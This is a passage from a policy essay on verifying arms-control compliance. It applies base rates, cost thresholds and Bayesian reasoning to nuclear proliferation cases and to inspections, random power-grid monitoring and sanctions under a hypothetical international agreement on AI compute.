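*Misunderestimation* counts 25 states that scholars think attempted to develop nuclear weapons at some point, about 13 percent of the world's roughly 190 states. If each attempt lasted ten years and the attempts were spread evenly over 60 years, about four states, or 2 percent, would have been trying at any one time. An analyst with no specific reason to suspect a state should start with an estimate nearer to 2 percent than to 13 percent.

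The rate is much higher among states that analysts already suspect. From the table above, it was 44 percent in 1957–58 and 84 percent in 1960–66. But these figures already include the evidence that caused the suspicion.

Undiscovered programmes distort all rates drawn from the record, because researchers count them as innocent. They also make the known indicators look too reliable. Suppose that 20 of 25 known programmes bought equipment illicitly, and that another five escaped discovery because they bought none that way. The record would show that 80 percent of programmes bought equipment illicitly, when the true share is 20 out of 30, or 67 percent.

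Researchers decide in hindsight which states had weapons programmes, and they disagree. Miller counts American suspicions of Sweden in the 1950s as errors, although Sweden did serious work on a weapons option. Using another scholar's list of programmes lowers the measured accuracy of the 199 assessments from about 78 to 75 percent.

A prediction can also fail because governments acted on it. If Washington predicts that an ally will build a bomb and persuades it to stop, the prediction looks like a false alarm in the record. Miller calls the fear that nuclear energy would spread weapons a partly "self-defeating prophecy" for this reason. The rates may also be out of date. *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (Kaplow, 2024) points out that the causes of proliferation may have changed as technology spread and treaties came into force.

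AI has no comparable set of resolved cases, so analysts have to borrow any starting probability from other fields.

### The probability that justifies an inspection

Suppose that inspecting an innocent site costs 1 unit, in money, exposed secrets and ill will, and that missing a violation costs 4. If the probability of a violation is *p*, the expected cost of inspecting is (1 − *p*) × 1, and the expected cost of staying away is *p* × 4. Inspecting is cheaper whenever *p* is above 20 percent. In general:

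*threshold = cost of acting against an innocent programme ÷ (that cost + cost of missing a violation)*

The hypothetical site with the sonar recordings passes this test at the uncorrected 28 percent but fails it at the corrected 16.5 percent, so counting one commercial secret three times would be enough to trigger an inspection.

The next table keeps the harm from a missed violation at 4 and changes the harm each response would do to an innocent programme. All the harm values are invented.

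| Response | Cost if the programme is innocent | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Private question | 0.05 | 1% |
| Request for documents | 0.2 | 5% |
| Managed access | 0.5 | 11% |
| Challenge inspection | 1 | 20% |
| Licence denial | 2 | 33% |
| Sanctions | 8 | 67% |
| Military force | 60 | 94% |

These thresholds assume that the response would stop the violation. If inspectors would find only half of all violations, an inspection would prevent a loss of 2 instead of 4, and its threshold would rise from 20 to 33 percent. Even the uncorrected 28 percent would then be too low to justify an inspection. Force may also fail to stop a violation, because an air strike on a data centre would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

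### From a private question to sanctions

Asking a company a private question takes little effort, and the answer can change the decision. Consider 1,000 sites like this one, of which 165 are doing banned work. If nobody asks or inspects, the missed violations produce a loss of 660 units. Suppose a diplomat asks each company who wanted its sonar recordings. At the rates used earlier, 501 innocent companies and 25 guilty ones can produce a convincing customer. Inspecting only the others reduces the total loss to 434 units, with 334 from needless visits and about 100 from missed violations. Asking all 1,000 questions would add about 40 units.

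If the answer is unsatisfactory, the next step is to request documents, such as the contract for the recordings, proof of delivery and a record of how the chips have been used. A company can easily forge its own documents, but this is harder when a port authority or an electricity supplier holds a matching copy.

The next step after documents is managed access to the closed hall. If the company refused, the ratio of 14 used earlier for such refusals would raise the probability from 16.5 percent to 73 percent, which is above the threshold for sanctions. That increase would be too large for this site, because the company has already refused access to the hall once and the two refusals probably have the same cause. A government should ask why the company refused and offer a narrower visit before it considers a penalty.

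In a challenge inspection, international inspectors visit at short notice because another state has alleged a violation. Unlike an inspection, denying a licence to export more chips does not need the suspect state's cooperation, and the exporting government can approve the sale later if the suspicion proves wrong. The government may therefore reasonably act earlier than the table suggests. However, denying the licence does not affect the 100,000 H100-equivalents already at the site.

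Sanctions can cut a company off from banks, suppliers and customers, most of whom have nothing to do with the suspected work. The site's corrected result reaches the 67 percent threshold, at 71 percent, only if the analyst starts from a probability of 20 percent instead of 2. A minister should be reluctant to impose sanctions when the case depends so heavily on a starting probability that nobody can verify.

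### Why nobody has used challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since it came into force in 1997. Any member can ask for an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the convention's Executive Council can stop it only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the United States has publicly accused other members, including Russia and Iran, of breaking the convention.

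One likely reason is that the simple threshold leaves out some of the accuser's possible losses. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the accused state may retaliate by demanding to inspect the accuser. If these problems add a loss of 1 unit for the accuser whether or not the suspicion is correct, the threshold rises from 20 to 40 percent.

A search that finds nothing could also help a guilty state. Under the convention, the host can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them inside the requested perimeter. A state that used the time to move its weapons could then present the result as proof of innocence. An AI developer would need far less time to copy a model elsewhere and delete the original.

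Long disuse of the procedure makes the problem worse, because the first request would now look like an extraordinary accusation. States also have quieter options under the convention, such as asking each other for clarification. Some supporters of the procedure would argue that it deters violations, and that nobody has needed it because states expect they would be caught if they cheated. The record is not enough to tell whether they are right, because successful deterrence and reluctance to accuse would both result in no requests.

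An AI agreement could make parties less reluctant to request short-notice inspections by requiring each party to accept a few every year. Inspections would then be routine, so a request would seem less like an accusation.

### Random inspections

Inspectors can avoid accusing anyone by choosing sites at random. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates how well this would work against an organisation that secretly trained one model on many small clusters across the United States. Each cluster would have the computing capacity of 16 H100s, about the most an owner could leave unregistered under the draft superintelligence agreement.

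A cluster on its own electricity meter would be easy to notice. It would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 households, while most businesses use far less power when closed. Parshall therefore assumes that the organisation would hide each cluster behind the meter of a business using at least five times as much power. About 235,000 American sites would be large enough.

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in two years would take about 131 such clusters. Inspectors who made 2,649 random visits a year would see 2.3 percent of the possible hosts over those two years. Any one cluster would probably escape inspection, but the chance that all 131 would is only 5 percent.

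| Operations in the secret run | Hidden clusters | Inspections a year for a 95% chance of finding one | Worst case, with clusters in much larger hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |

The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so the first two rows look feasible. But the estimate assumes that every visit to a host finds the cluster. If inspectors missed it on half of those visits, they would need about twice as many. The estimate also assumes that inspectors can trust the electricity data and that nobody uses a private generator, so it suits a government policing its own companies better than one checking a rival state.

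The method is poor at finding small violations. A run at the draft agreement's usual ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would need only one or two of these clusters, and inspectors would need roughly 90,000 to 110,000 visits a year for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Finding a cluster would not prove a violation, because the agreement allows an isolated cluster of that size. Inspectors would still have to show that it was working with others.

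Random inspection can deter a large project. Parshall notes that a rational organisation will cheat only if the probability of being caught is less than *gain ÷ (gain + penalty)*. A 95 percent chance of detection would therefore deter an organisation that valued the secret model at less than 19 times the penalty, but not a government that expected the model to decide a war.

### How an innocent programme can clear itself

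A denial is easy to make, so the people running an innocent programme need to offer something that those running a guilty one would find difficult or dangerous to provide. The company with the sonar recordings could give inspectors the port authority's telephone number, let them choose a sample of the recordings, and show how its whale-monitoring product uses them.

The company could also accept managed access to the closed hall. With the earlier figures, 95 percent of innocent states and 30 percent of guilty ones would agree. If the same rates applied to companies, agreement alone would lower the probability of banned work from 16.5 to about 6 percent. Early agreement is more convincing, because a guilty company could use a delay to clean the site.

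A state's willingness to accept permanent limits is also useful evidence of its intentions. Bollfrass found that intelligence analysts learned a lot from formal commitments, partly from which restrictions a government refused. If a state promised not to build a banned weapon but rejected every rule on testing one, analysts would have good reason to think it wanted to keep the option of testing.

None of this can prove that a state has no hidden site or will not change its mind. An accuser should therefore say in advance what would satisfy it. Otherwise, each answer can lead to another demand. A small company may be unable to pay for lawyers and auditors or withstand weeks of disruption, so its failure to clear itself is weaker evidence than the same failure by a large one.

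### When an accusation causes secrecy

A public accusation can lead the managers of an innocent programme to act as if they were guilty. They may stop talking to journalists, hide purchases from hostile suppliers and keep inspectors away from anything that might look bad. After Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. A state with a secret weapons plan might have done this, but so might a state that feared inspectors' reports would help its enemies choose targets.

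A public accusation also makes later evidence less useful. Suppose, as before, that 5 percent of innocent states and 70 percent of guilty ones would refuse a private request for managed access. If the accusation raised these shares to 30 and 80 percent, the likelihood ratio of a refusal would fall from 14 to about 2.7. An analyst who kept using 14 would count refusals provoked by the accusation as evidence that it was true.

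But keeping quiet for fear of provoking secrecy also has drawbacks. Outside pressure helped to stop weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan, and Miller's explanation of why so few energy programmes led to bombs depends on states expecting others to notice and object. Bollfrass found that stricter IAEA inspections tended to improve intelligence estimates, even though inspectors were checking declared sites.

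Taking the responses in this order reduces the danger. A private question lets a government explain itself without appearing to give in to an enemy, and routine or random visits don't imply an accusation. If the accuser does go public, its analysts should date every act of concealment, because a hall that the company closed a year before the accusation is better evidence than one it closed the week after.
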